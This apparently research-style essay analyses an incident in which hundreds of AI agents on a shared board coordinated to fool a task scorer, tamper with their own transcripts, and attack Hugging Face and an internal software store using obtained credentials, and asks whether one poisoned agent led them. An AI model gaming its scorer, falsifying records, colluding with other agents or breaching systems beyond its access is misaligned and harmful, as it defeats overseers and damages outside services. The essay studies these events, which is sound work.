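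These cases come closest to capture, because the recruits did things they were reluctant to do. But the recruiters appealed to the good of the whole board, and the investigators don't trace all of these appeals back to PHASEONE[big]. Poisoned agents also thought they had nothing to lose, and an agent that still hoped to pass could behave differently. Agent 49903, which had invented the trip-wire, deleted its script when it was about to submit its own work, because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

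The recruiters' main argument was also wrong. With no check on transcripts, a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Some recruits therefore probably gave up a pass to learn about a check that didn't exist. The recruiters seem to have believed the argument, and it had been posted on the board before PHASEONE[big] arrived. A shared false belief can make agents act against their own interests without a captor.

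### What the agents already had in common

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. During training, agents had occasionally exchanged information through improvised channels, and OpenAI found that training reinforced this behavior, so PHASEONE[big] did not have to persuade the agents that cooperating was a good idea.

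The board also attracted agents with the same problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

(93/198) / (7/700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Most agents on the board therefore had good reason to want a general way of fooling the scorer, whoever was handing out the work.

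Similar agents also had the same ideas independently. On July 9 one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no agent used it. About five hours later another agent apparently reinvented mailboxes, and this time they spread. Agents often understood messages that look too short to make sense, possibly because the sender and reader were instances of the same model with similar tasks. When hundreds of such agents do the same thing, they can look as if they are following orders.

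PHASEONE[big] did have one aim that only some of the other agents shared. Like nearly all of them, it wanted its flag to look legitimate, but because it was poisoned, it also wanted to remove the evidence that it had seen the flag too early. More than 15% of its assignments concerned changing transcripts, a somewhat larger share than on the board as a whole. If an agent that wasn't poisoned had inherited the founder's notes, the agents on the board might have put less work into changing transcripts. The difference may have been small, though, because at least 20% of all the agents in the investigators' transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with them.

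### The turn to Hugging Face

News coverage portrayed the group as an organization with a leader. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss". Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called PHASEONE[big] the "one lead agent". Rodriguez instead called the founder "basically the ringleader" of the hacks. Greenblatt made the narrower claim that PHASEONE[big] orchestrated a significant fraction of the research into cheating.

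Different agents led the attack at different stages. On July 9, the founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone could log in. The next day agent 38148c, probably on an assignment from an agent called MARB051, found working credentials. Early on July 11, 38148c discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. MARB051 dropped its own project to organize the work, and hundreds of agents joined within hours. Later that day JAN183411 got deeper into the servers and became one of the main coordinators. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

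Wijk and colleagues write that PHASEONE[big] "was not a primary coordinator of the attack". It sent some agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and the programs in their tasks. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to stop pursuing the question, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. The largest change in what the board worked on therefore came from another agent's discovery. PHASEONE[big] did not oppose that change, so the episode doesn't show whether it could have prevented the change.

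The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
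| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Three-quarters of them mentioned no assignment, and the other quarter could have received one from any agent. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. Agents can also follow a leader without an assignment if the leader influences what agents on the board treat as urgent. Still, nearly all of them wanted to know about the scorer, which agents had wanted since the board's first night.

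### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. All eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Work on the attack then fell sharply.

This could mean that the group depended on its coordinators. But many ordinary agents stopped too, and those that remained had less reason to continue because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. The number of messages per remaining agent would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose 500 agents had been sending 5,000 messages an hour. If 200 were left and sent 2,000 an hour, the fall would be due entirely to having fewer agents. If they sent only 500, the remaining agents had also slowed down, either because they had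 lost their coordinators or because they had less reason to continue.

New coordinators appeared quickly, and by July 13 an agent called CDA23 was organizing an attack on the internal OpenAI software store that hosted the board. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name that morning, CDA23 and others began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could tell who had sent them. By the end of the day, nineteen agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages.

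Agents had already replaced one another on a smaller scale. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown and took over when no one vetoed it. The original owner later returned and thanked the teammate. If any coordinator is this easy to replace, none has much lasting control, and shutting down PHASEONE[big] might not have changed the board's direction for long.

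### Leaders in the AI Village

In the AI Village project, agents from several companies share chat rooms and work on goals that the organizers set. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes how the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 after a three-way tie and a runoff. The group then spent three days repairing a text game, often adding new bugs as they fixed old ones.

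The agents later trained a leader of their own. In the organizers' account, *AIs finetune their own leader*, GPT-5.5 was the first to address what leadership should mean. The organizers put the resulting Fine-Tuned Leader in charge on June 1, 2026. AI Digest reports that within minutes it chose a project, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, and gave each agent in its room a part to build. The agents had a working version within the hour.

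This was not capture, because the organizers had appointed the leader and made following it the official goal. Still, a leader with a different idea would probably have got a different product, so the goal swap might well show more control here than it would for PHASEONE[big].

The leader's control was also incomplete. It ordered the agents not to pause, but Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly paused. Agents in the other chat room pursued their own projects, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, produced hundreds of thousands of short philosophical texts. When the leader ran out of credits one afternoon, its team filled the time with reviews and tests until it returned. After finishing a job, Gemini 3.5 Flash often searched old messages for new instructions instead of finding something useful to do.

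OpenAI's agents already had a problem to solve and did not wait for instructions. When coordinators disappeared, other agents took over the organizing. A leader's own goal may matter most when its followers have no goal of their own. The comparison with the Village is weak evidence for this, since the models and rules differed. Claude models also wrote the Village summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes.

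### Evidence that could settle the question

I think a shared aim explains the July events better than capture does. PHASEONE[big] probably changed which ideas got attention and who worked on them, but there is little sign that the board pursued anything its members did not already want. However, the evidence for this has serious gaps.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to July 13. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. A summary that accepted PHASEONE[big]'s view of events would overstate its power. The estimate that it sent 10% of assignments is also uncertain, because it compares counts from two different methods. The investigators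 also searched for team structures and large joint projects, but did not have time to read many of the results.

The best test would be to rerun the same tasks with two versions of PHASEONE[big], one with the goal of fooling the scorer and the other with the goal of getting the agents to report the impossible tasks to OpenAI. If the agents ignored the second version and found another coordinator, the shared aim would be the better explanation. Nobody can currently run this test with the original model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, but a similar model might give useful results.

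Researchers could answer part of the question from existing records, without a new experiment. The investigators rated the most important messages from 1 to 5 by how much each changed what its reader did, and used the ratings to compare projects. Adding up the ratings by sender would show whether PHASEONE[big] influenced agents more than other coordinators did. Researchers could also check what the nine sampled agents were doing just before they received assignments from PHASEONE[big]. It was steering them if most abandoned other plans, but if they were already working on the same problem, it mainly kept them from duplicating work.

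The investigators report that the original instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness, but Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it trained the research model. If the prompt or the training pushed agents to keep going no matter what, that would explain much of their common purpose without any influence from PHASEONE[big].
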